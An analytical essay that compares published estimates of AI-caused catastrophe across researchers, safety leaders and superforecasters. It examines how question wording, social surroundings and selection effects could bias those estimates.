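# Do Forecasters' Social Surroundings Push Estimates of AI Catastrophe Up or Down?

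## The published estimates and the groups behind them

Since the mid-2010s, AI researchers, company staff and professional forecasters have published estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will do humanity very large and lasting harm. People in the field informally call this chance p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The estimates range from below 1% to above 90% and cluster by group. Forecasters with top records in prediction tournaments tend to give low estimates, people who work on AI safety give high ones, and AI researchers as a whole fall in between. These differences may partly reflect evidence that one group has and another lacks, but they may also come from forecasters' social surroundings, including who joins each group, whom its members trust, what they read and who pays them.

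Two people who both answer "10%" may also have different events in mind, because "AI catastrophe" is a general term for very large harm from AI. The narrowest outcome it covers is extinction, the death of all humans. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control of their future for good. "Takeover" usually refers to AI systems seizing that control, whether or not people survive. Estimates can also differ in the causes they include. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) separates humans turning very powerful AI into a weapon from humans losing control of it, and an estimate may include one or both.

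### The numbers

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. For the 2023 wave, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Kestin and Soares (2026) use the mean for comparison in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. These answers are now three years old, but researchers writing in November 2026 still relied on the 2023 medians. In October 2025, Grace still described the results of a 2024 wave as "coming soon" in *FAQ*, a guide to the survey's methods.

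Smaller groups have answered related questions. A 2022 tournament collected forecasts from 88 superforecasters (people with top records in short-range, checkable forecasting) and 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risk. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety gave estimates before a summit on existential risk. A month later, Kestin and Soares polled the audience of a Harvard talk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents forecasts that a standing panel, LEAP, made in May and June. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own.

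In September 2026, several researchers at the leading companies publicly gave personal estimates of the risk from AI. Evan Hubinger, whose team at Anthropic looks for failures in the company's alignment methods, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

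Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned of AI risk without giving a number. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November, he had told a Toronto audience of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026).

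| Group or person | Date | Sample | Outcome | Horizon and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 88 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, same tournament | 2022 | Part of the 59 specialists | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Authors at leading AI venues | Autumn 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
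| Delphi experts | Late 2025 | 272 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | Five years; no added safeguards | Mean 21.5% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Harvard audience | March 2026 | 89 | Same as for the AI authors | No date; companies "largely unimpeded" | Median about 50% before the talk, 70% after |
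| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Standing panel | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100; slow or rapid AI progress | Median 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | One person | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Reported October 2026 | One person | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams | September 2026 | One person | Extinction | Three years; no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
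| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | One person | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" |

Researchers have also said how fast they want AI to advance. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked which pace of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress while 39% chose faster. In a 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers that Tech Brew (2025) covered, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (work on the most capable systems). The three surveys used different questions, and a news report is weak evidence for the latest result, but together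 they may show that researchers are becoming more cautious.

Wanting to slow AI development also doesn't imply any particular probability of catastrophe. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. The signers asked for the means to slow down, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could support that as readily as someone who puts it at 50%.

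### Outcomes, horizons and conditions

The LEAP experts' estimates depended heavily on the severity of the event. Their median was 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same year, it was 5%, even assuming rapid AI progress. Superforecasters put the smaller event at 70%, so their low extinction estimates from 2022 do not show that they are unconcerned about AI in general. The Delphi study's 21.5% should be compared with the estimates for the smaller event, because a financial loss of over $100 billion is enough to meet the study's definition of catastrophe.

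A forecast's horizon is the period it covers. With rapid progress, the LEAP experts' median for the larger catastrophe rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out the arithmetic with a hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe strikes in a given month if none has struck before. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, a probability of about 11%.

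If the hazard stayed at Hubinger's figure of 10% per decade, the same arithmetic would give a risk of about 54% by 2100. If the danger instead peaks when AI first outstrips human abilities and then fades, the figure for 2100 could be only a little above 10%. Converting a ten-year estimate into a long-run one therefore requires a view about how the danger changes over time.

A conditional estimate applies only if a stated condition is met. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies develop AI at full speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this with the 25% chance that another group, Samotsvety Forecasting, gave for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and notes that the full-speed figure should be higher. The figures need not conflict. Someone who accepts the 75%, thinks full-speed development has a one-in-three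 chance of happening and sees almost no danger otherwise would estimate 25% overall. Williams's 70% is likewise a forecast for a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, and doesn't show how likely Williams thinks that world is.

### Wording and averages in the 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three wordings of the extinction question. The general wording, which produced the 5% median, covered any way AI advances might cause extinction or severe disempowerment. The loss-of-control wording, which 661 people answered, covered only cases where humans cannot control advanced AI systems. The third wording, which 655 people answered, limited the general question to the next hundred years.

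The hundred-year version again had a median of 5%. The loss-of-control version had a median of 10%, even though it covers only some of the catastrophes that count under the general wording and so cannot be more likely. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the event easier to picture. The jump also looks larger than it is because people answer in round numbers. On the general wording, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, compared with 51% on the loss-of-control wording, and that small difference was enough to double the median.

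A few high answers can also raise a mean sharply. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is 17.6%. The AI authors' answers are similarly skewed, so "researchers say 5%" (the median) and "researchers say 16%" (the mean) are both accurate reports of one question. In another part of the survey, respondents assumed that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and divided 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered the highest answers.

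The answer format can matter far more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents who answered in percent gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. The median was about 750,000 times lower when the answer took the form "1 in X". Many people seem to have no settled number in mind for very unlikely events, and a small percentage may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

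In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich raised the more basic objection that questions framed around extinction promote the idea that AI threatens to cause it. Grace defends the result mainly by pointing out that all versions of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%. That is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular wording, but every version mentioned extinction, so the similar medians don't answer Dietterich's objection.

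For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers to name their greatest worry in their own words. Most named something other than existential threat, according to the team's summary in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. But someone who worries most about misinformation can also put the probability of extinction at 5%. The open question measures what comes to mind first, not the probability people would give extinction once they considered it.

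### How much disagreement is left

Percentage points are a poor way to compare these groups' estimates. An increase from 0.38% to 3% is less than three points, but it makes the event about eight times as likely. Log-odds work for both small and large probabilities. The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are the natural logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds are 1 to 19 at 5% and 1 to 3 at 25%, so moving from 5% to 25% multiplies the odds by 6.3 and adds 1.85 to the log-odds.

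Excluding the Harvard audience, the widest gap between group medians in the table is between the superforecasters, at 0.38%, and the AI safety leaders, at 25%. Their odds differ by a factor of 87, or 4.5 in log-odds. But the safety leaders were estimating extinction or disempowerment from any cause, while the superforecasters were estimating extinction from AI alone. With rapid progress, the median LEAP expert attributes about two-thirds of global catastrophic risk to AI, and applying that share as a rough correction lowers the safety leaders' 25% to about 17%. If a quarter of that is extinction, the comparable figure is about 4%, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 11, or 2.4 in log-odds. If half is extinction, the factor is 24. The extinction share is a guess, though at least one safety leader put extinction below 10% while seeing a significant chance of disempowerment.

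The safety leaders and the AI authors were closer to answering the same question. Removing non-AI causes in the same way cuts the gap between their estimates from a factor of 6.3 to about 3.8. The time horizon explains little of the gap, since the AI authors' median was the same whether the question specified a hundred years or gave no date. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

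The Harvard audience answered the authors' general question with the added assumption that companies proceed "largely unimpeded", and before the talk its odds were 19 times the authors'. The LEAP experts' odds for 2100 are 5.4 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Even if the added assumption had an effect that large, the audience's odds would still be 3.5 times the authors' after adjusting for it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI language models gave about 10% on the general wording without that assumption, which is much nearer to the researchers' estimate than to the Harvard audience's.

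In these three comparisons, matching the questions removes between a quarter and three-fifths of the gap in log-odds. The higher group's odds are still roughly 3.5 to 11 times the lower group's, or more if extinction makes up a larger share of the safety leaders' estimate. The 2022 tournament needs no such adjustment because superforecasters and AI experts forecast the same event by the same date. The experts' odds were eight times higher, but the small samples make that factor uncertain. The 95% intervals run from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. Epoch AI analysed forecasts from a group of mostly junior AI professionals, who answered a question closely matched to one put to the AI authors. Three-quarters of the professionals gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, while 38% of the AI authors gave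 10% or more.

People within a single group disagree even more. The 59 safety leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, a factor of 361 in the odds, although they all answered the same question in the same month.

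## When a social cause of belief counts as a bias

Even disagreement this wide does not show that any forecaster is biased, because some errors may be random and some forecasters may have evidence that others lack. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias* (2022), defines bias as a systematic, non-random departure from a norm or standard of correctness. For a probability estimate, the standard is the probability that the forecaster's evidence supports. A group is biased upwards if its estimates tend to exceed that probability across many questions of the same kind, and downwards if they tend to fall below it.

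### Bias, noise, evidence and values

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains the differences with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks forecasters for the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing more should say 25%. One who has seen the first toss should say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. These two disagree in every round because one has extra information, but neither is biased.

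Now suppose a forecaster sees the first toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. This forecaster says 60% or 0%, which averages 30% over many rounds, and the extra five points are bias. Another forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one. This forecaster's estimates of 50% or 0% have no connection to the outcome, but they still average the correct 25%, so the errors are noise.

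To apply these ideas to real forecasts, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up every past and future signal that bears on an event. The event happens if the total, *Z*, is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading, *R*, of that total. Bias is the average of *R* minus the average of *Z*. Information is the covariance of *R* and *Z*, which measures how closely the reading follows the total. Noise is the variance of *R* minus that covariance, or the variation in the reading that is unrelated to the outcome.

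In this model, bias shifts a group's average reading, while noise spreads its members' readings apart. The safety leaders' widely scattered answers could therefore be very noisy without the group being biased. The same team reports in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. An average of 1,321 AI researchers' answers may therefore have very little noise left but still reflect the full effect of any bias the researchers share.

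Having different values is not a bias either. Two people who both put the risk at 5% can disagree about whether it is worth taking. But values distort an estimate if someone who believes the risk is 3% reports 10% because they think an ignored warning would do more harm than a false alarm, or reports 1% for fear of encouraging heavy regulation.

### The debunking argument

Philosophers use the name "debunking argument" for an attempt to undermine a belief by pointing to its causes. For a social cause, the argument runs as follows:

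1. A social cause, such as a school or a workplace, explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That cause would have produced the belief whether or not it were true.
3. The belief therefore deserves less confidence than the person has in it.

To count as a bias, a social cause must do more than play some part in the person's history. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been more talented at music. That is no reason to doubt relativity, because Einstein still needed evidence and reasoning to reach it. A debunking argument works only if the social cause prevents evidence and reasoning from connecting the belief to the truth.

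The second premise is often partly true. Suppose working at an AI company would make 60% of new engineers worried if AI were dangerous and 30% if it were not. An outsider who hears that an engineer is worried should then double the odds of danger, because the worry is twice as likely if the danger is real. If the company would make 60% of them worried either way, the outsider learns nothing from the worry about whether AI is dangerous.

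A doctor might believe that a drug lowers blood pressure because a medical school taught it. The school caused the belief, but it probably would have taught something else if the drug had failed in trials, so the second premise is false. The argument is stronger against belief in an untested treatment that the school teaches out of custom.

Someone who grew up in a sect may believe that its founder was a prophet. The sect would have taught this whether or not it was true, and children in rival sects are just as sure about their own founders. Both premises hold here, so the belief deserves much less confidence unless the believer has since found other grounds for it. The same elders may also have taught the child arithmetic, but that is no reason to doubt the arithmetic, because a child who learned the wrong sums would soon have found out.

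An engineer who became worried after joining an AI company falls between the doctor and the sect member. The company may have shown the engineer unpublished test results, which would have been reassuring if its systems were easy to control. But the engineer also gained colleagues who may have been worried before any results came in. If the engineer would be just as worried had the tests gone well, the worry probably comes from the colleagues.

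The job may also have drawn the engineer's attention to a good argument. Kahane discusses the hypothesis that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease first led Marx to the subject, a critic would still have to find flaws in the reasons he gave. A successful debunking argument shows only that a belief is unjustified, so an engineer who merely copied worried colleagues could still be right.

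### Objections and replies

Much of the philosophical debate concerns the case of G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold by meaning alone, and synthetic ones, while Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as a factor that has affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

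According to Vavova, Ronald Dworkin responds that people with good reasons for a belief can count themselves lucky to have had the right upbringing. Vavova answers with a thought experiment. People watch a short video, then read data that convince them that pet therapy helps chronically ill patients. The experimenters then reveal that half of the participants saw a video with hidden cues that pushed them towards this reading of the data. A participant can't argue that they must have seen the video without cues because pet therapy works. If a fair reading of the data supports 90%, and the participant would have said 50% without the data, an even chance of having seen the cues should lower the estimate to about 70%.

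Critics object to such reasoning because every belief has some irrelevant influence behind it, and if that were enough to undermine a belief, nobody could be confident of anything. Vavova agrees that it is not enough. She argues that people should revise a belief only to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. The participants in the thought experiment have such a reason because they know the chance that they saw the cues, but someone who merely realises that they could have grown up elsewhere does not.

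A stricter rule would tell people to revise a belief whenever they lack independent grounds for trusting themselves. Roger White, whose work Vavova discusses, is suspicious of that rule because it resembles the premises of general sceptical arguments. He also thinks that irrelevant influences are troubling only because they point to disagreement. For him, Cohen's problem is that capable people at Harvard reached the opposite conclusion. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everyone, the lack of dissent would be no comfort. If White were right, forecasters at an AI company where everyone agreed would have less to worry about, but their agreement could equally come from a shared influence.

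Independent reasons are hard to find in disputes about AI. A safety researcher who defends high estimates by citing the arguments for AI risk is relying on the reasoning in dispute, as is a sceptic who cites the arguments against it. Better evidence of bias would be that a group also overrates dangers in other subjects, or that newcomers adopt its estimates before learning much about AI.

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, draws a different distinction, between failing to follow one's own standards of reasoning and having been taught different standards. If Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards, but students at each are too easily convinced by their own professors, a student who learns this should become less confident. Elga compares the student to a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel, then notices that the plane is high enough for oxygen deprivation, which can impair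 judgement without warning. The pilot should doubt the calculation even if it is correct. But if the schools teach different standards and students apply them perfectly, Elga thinks the students have no new reason for doubt, because they have broken no rule that they accept.

Schechter disagrees in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, arguing that if people's standards reliably lead them to the truth, that striking fact needs an explanation. Someone who learns that their standards came from an irrelevant factor may no longer have an explanation, and should usually become less confident even if they have broken no rule.

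Both situations probably occur among AI forecasters. Some may accept a weak argument from an admired colleague that they would reject from a stranger. Others may have learned different standards, such as starting from how often similar events have happened or reasoning from how AI systems work. Schechter's view seems more convincing for the second group. Superforecasters can explain well why their methods work on short-range political questions, because they have practised on questions with known answers. Neither they nor safety researchers have practised on human extinction, so both should be less confident about it.

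### Worried and unworried forecasters

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a debunking argument against worried forecasters. They suggest that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then constantly hear the same message from those around them. They write that a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. They also suspect that forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. These are plausible reasons for estimates to be too high, but the essay does not measure the size of each effect.

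The same argument applies to unworried forecasters. People who expect AI to be an ordinary technology have little reason to join the safety community, and may hear mostly from others who share that expectation. In some university departments and companies, giving a low estimate may be a way to show level-headedness. If these surroundings would have made people dismissive whether or not AI was dangerous, their low estimates also deserve less confidence. Having less confidence in an estimate of 0.1% generally means raising it, just as having less confidence in an estimate of 90% means lowering it.

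Kahane notes that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute, and in that case neither side wins by default. But they may weaken one side more than the other. Vavova considers the possibility that graduate students are swayed by charismatic teachers. If Harvard's teachers were more charismatic than Oxford's, Harvard graduates would have more reason to doubt what they learned. Similarly, evidence that one group of AI forecasters relies more on a few admired figures would count more against that group's estimates.

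### Why one event cannot reveal a bias

The direct way to find a bias would be to compare estimates with the correct probability, which nobody knows. Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias in forecasts of a single event "difficult, arguably impossible". Humanity's survival so far is almost no help, because nearly every forecaster expected it.

Even survival to 2100 would be weak evidence about which forecaster was right. Someone who estimated a 5% risk of extinction by then gave survival a 95% chance, and someone who estimated 25% gave it a 75% chance, so survival would favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.27. Extinction would favour the second by a factor of five, but nobody would be left to learn from it.

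A gap between two groups' estimates shows at most how much their biases differ. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave odds of extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. If both groups had the same evidence, the experts' odds may have been too high by a factor of eight, or the superforecasters' too low by the same factor. The groups could also have erred in opposite directions, each by a factor of nearly three, or in the same direction by different amounts.

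### Four indirect tests

Researchers therefore have to look for bias indirectly. Past forecasts and older technologies have known outcomes, which can show whether people's estimates were too high or too low. Experiments and studies of people who change jobs can show that social surroundings affect estimates, but not whether they make them more accurate.

The most direct of these tests uses the same people's forecasts on questions that have since been settled. Over many events, a bias appears as a consistent gap between a group's predictions and how often things happened. Satopää and colleagues applied their model to four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community and found that even training meant to reduce bias had improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, so not every bad forecast should be blamed on bias.

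Skill on such questions may not carry over to a unique event decades away. Good overall scores can also hide exaggerated fears of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, except that one never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher under a widely used scoring rule. Roughly a thousand would be enough if both answered the same questions and the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1%, but a thousand questions about rare AI events would still be hard to write and slow to settle.

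In an exposure experiment, researchers choose at random who reads an article or hears an argument, so the people exposed are otherwise similar to those who aren't. This tests whether the social cause affects belief, but people may change their estimates because they have learned something true. The Harvard audience's median rose after the talk, but even a randomly chosen comparison group would not have shown how much of the rise came from learning. Researchers could investigate this by giving some people a sound argument and others a flawed one, with the same endorsements. If both had the same effect, the endorsements would probably matter more than the evidence. Researchers may still learn little from a short experiment about the effect of spending years among like-minded colleagues.

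Upbringing and schooling also influence people who change jobs, but comparing a person's estimates before and after a move holds those influences fixed, which comparing two companies' staff does not. In Elga's version of Cohen's story, a coin toss decides which university the student attends, but real workers choose their jobs, sometimes because their views have already begun to change. A new job also brings new information along with new colleagues. Departures may be more informative than arrivals, because people who leave a company keep most of what they learned there but escape much of the pressure to agree with colleagues. If their estimates soon return to where they were before the job, pressure is a likely explanation, although a grievance or a new employer could have the same effect.

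Researchers can compare what insiders and outsiders in older fields, such as nuclear power and medicine, once believed with what happened. The choice of cases can distort the result, because people are more likely to remember disasters that experts dismissed than dismissals that proved correct. A correct warning can also look false if it led engineers to fix the fault in time. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no past event resembles AI extinction closely enough to supply a probability for it. That objection is weaker here because this test concerns how people judge risks in certain social conditions. Employees at a chemical company and an AI company may face similar pressure to play down a danger, even though the dangers have little in common.

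## Selection: who joins, who is invited and who answers

A group can give unusually high or low estimates even if none of its members ever changed their minds, because people with certain views may have been more likely to end up in it. Researchers call this a selection effect. It can arise when people choose a profession, when organisers choose whom to invite to a survey or event, and when invitees choose whether to answer. The 59 AI safety leaders with the 25% median went through all three kinds of selection. They had taken up work on catastrophic risks, a summit's organisers had invited them, and they had answered the questions and let the organisers publish their answers.

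A survey team can invite a wider range of people and pay them to respond. It can do much less about selection through career choice, because someone who considered AI safety work but went into medicine instead is probably not on any survey team's mailing list.

### Choosing a profession

A simple model shows how far career choice alone could separate safety researchers' estimates from everyone else's. Suppose that the log-odds of people's estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the equivalent of 5%, with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two-thirds of people would then answer between 1% and 19%. Suppose also that everyone whose estimate is above 10%, and only those people, become safety researchers.

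In log-odds, the centre of 5% is −2.94 and the cut-off of 10% is −2.20. The cut-off is therefore 0.75, or half a standard deviation, above the centre, and 31% of the population lies beyond it. The median safety researcher has half of that 31% above them, which puts them 1.02 standard deviations above the centre, at a log-odds of −1.42, or about 19%. The median of the other 69% is 0.40 standard deviations below the centre, at a log-odds of −3.54, or about 3%.

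The safety researchers' odds are now eight times everyone else's, the same factor by which the AI experts and the superforecasters differed in the 2022 tournament. Selection alone can produce a gap of that size, without anyone learning anything or copying anyone, but this doesn't show that selection caused the tournament gap.

The result depends on how much people disagreed initially. In the model, the middle half of the population spans 11 percentage points. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a span of 19 points for the middle half of answers to the general extinction question in the 2023 author survey. Setting the model's standard deviation to 2 brings its spread closer to the survey's and moves the two medians to 25% and 2%.

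A sharp cut-off is unrealistic because almost a third of the population would become safety researchers and none of them would answer below 10%, whereas at least one of the safety leaders answered 5%. Suppose instead that joining is rare and that the chance of joining doubles with each increase of one in log-odds, so that someone who answers 12.5% is twice as likely to join as someone who answers 5%. The joiners' log-odds still form a bell curve, but its centre moves up by ln 2 × 1.5², or 1.56, which gives a median of 20%. The median for everyone else stays close to 5%. So even a fairly mild tendency for worried people to join can quadruple a profession's median.

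Both versions leave out most of what goes into choosing a career, such as skills, salaries and friends. They also leave out what happens after people join, when safety researchers learn more about AI and spend their days with worried colleagues.

The model also leaves out why people's estimates differed in the first place, which determines whether anyone is biased. If the evidence supports 5% and the differences are random, the cut-off biases the safety researchers' estimates upward and the others' downward, even though the population's median was right. But if the people above 10% had noticed a danger that the rest had missed, the safety researchers may be closer to the truth.

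### Filters that lower estimates

Selection can also lower estimates, because worried people may refuse to build a technology they consider dangerous, or may resign. By the same arithmetic, if the chance of working at an AI company halved with each one-unit increase in a person's log-odds of catastrophe, the median employee would answer about 1%.

In the 2023 author survey, however, researchers in industry and academia both had a median estimate of 5%. A filter that strong therefore seems unlikely across industry as a whole, though many firms in it don't build frontier systems. At the leading AI companies, worried people have a reason to stay away but also a reason to join, because safety teams want to hire them. Employees also decide whether to make their views public. Hubinger, Nanda and Williams did so in September 2026, and a colleague who puts the risk at 1% had less reason to.

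AI research as a whole may attract enthusiasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% of AI researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier poll, though researchers may also know more about the benefits. But optimism about AI's capabilities is different from optimism about its safety. Someone who expects machines to outperform people at everything has more reason to fear losing control than someone who expects the technology to stall.

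A similar selection effect may operate among generalist forecasters. A superforecaster who decides that AI is very dangerous may start working on it full-time, while one who thinks the risk is small may keep forecasting elections and wars. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the specialists but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a priority risk. The two groups therefore had different social surroundings before the tournament began.

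Career changes alone probably can't explain much of the superforecasters' low median, though. If the original group's estimates had a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, and the most worried fifth left to work on AI, the median would have fallen from about 0.55% to the observed 0.38%. That is a small change compared with the eightfold gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. Some excellent forecasters, such as the Samotsvety group, also give higher estimates and keep forecasting.

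### Whom organisers invite

The safety leaders answered their survey before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. Their median estimate was 25%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 14% and 50%. The mean was higher, at 34.1%, partly because nine people answered 70% or more. The organisers warned that such a sample probably over-represents people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention.

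One critic went further and described an echo chamber. The critic said the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of views, gave them memos by some of the most central people in that circle, polled them, and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that this circle accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Several memos called for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting power. In the survey, 43 of the 59 leaders wanted more resources for that problem.

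An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people with such views, and that some popular memos and talks had stressed AI-enabled takeover. But the organisers soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and some of those they had first highlighted did less well. The organiser also thought that many attendees already held their views before the event and had probably answered before reading the memos, but did not have full data to confirm this.

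The memos are a bigger problem for the resource question than for the 25%, because the critic was complaining about which risk deserves attention, not how likely a catastrophe is. The invitations matter more for the 25%. Another commenter named five intellectual camps outside the summit's main circle, and an attendee thought about half were decently represented. The five camps included academic machine learning researchers, who tend to give lower estimates, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff tend to give very high ones. Inviting more people from every camp might therefore widen the range without moving the median much.

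Two earlier surveys of AI safety researchers, from around 2021, got very different results even though their invitation lists overlapped. A MIRI employee wrote to about 117 people, and 44 answered. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the future loses most of its value because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. Another team asked 75 people about the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI, including one caused by misuse. The median answer was only 10%, although this question covered more ways for things to go wrong.

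MIRI staff made up 19% of the people who gave an affiliation in the first survey and 2% in the second. Their median answer in the first survey was 70%. Leaving out MIRI staff and everyone who gave no affiliation lowers the first survey's median only from 30% to 26%, which closes about 15% of the gap between the two surveys' medians in log-odds. The second team also invited people from more organisations, including many that do not focus on advanced AI. The second survey's answer menu had 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

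The MIRI employee had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. On a closely related question in the survey, only 11 of the 19 respondents from these organisations gave an answer above 10%. People in a field can evidently misjudge their colleagues' views, perhaps because they hear mostly from people who agree with them.

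Audiences can also select themselves. A public talk on AI risk attracts people who already care about the subject, and Kestin and Soares list self-selection among the likely reasons their Harvard audience gave such high estimates even before the talk.

### Who answers

The AI author surveys mostly avoid selection by invitation within their field, because the survey teams write to everyone they can reach who has published in a chosen set of venues. But most don't reply. The response rate was 21% in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and 20% in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Later surveys had lower response rates, even though the 2023 team offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes.

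| Survey | Fieldwork | Response rate | How non-respondents differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 2016 | 21% | Little difference in citations, seniority, gender or country |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019–20 | 20% | More productive and highly cited; less often in academia |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 15% | More often women, highly cited or working in industry |
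| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | 7.6% started, 5.3% finished | No comparison reported |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited. Grace puts the rate at 4%, because they analysed 4,260 answers. It is probably fairest to compare the share of invited people who finished, which was 14% in Grace's survey and 5.3% in O'Donovan's.

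A low response rate biases a survey's average only if the people who answered differ, on average, from those who didn't. The error equals the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the difference between the two groups' averages. Suppose that 40% of respondents and 30% of non-respondents put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. The survey would overstate the true share by 8.5 percentage points at a 15% response rate and by 4 points at a 60% response rate.

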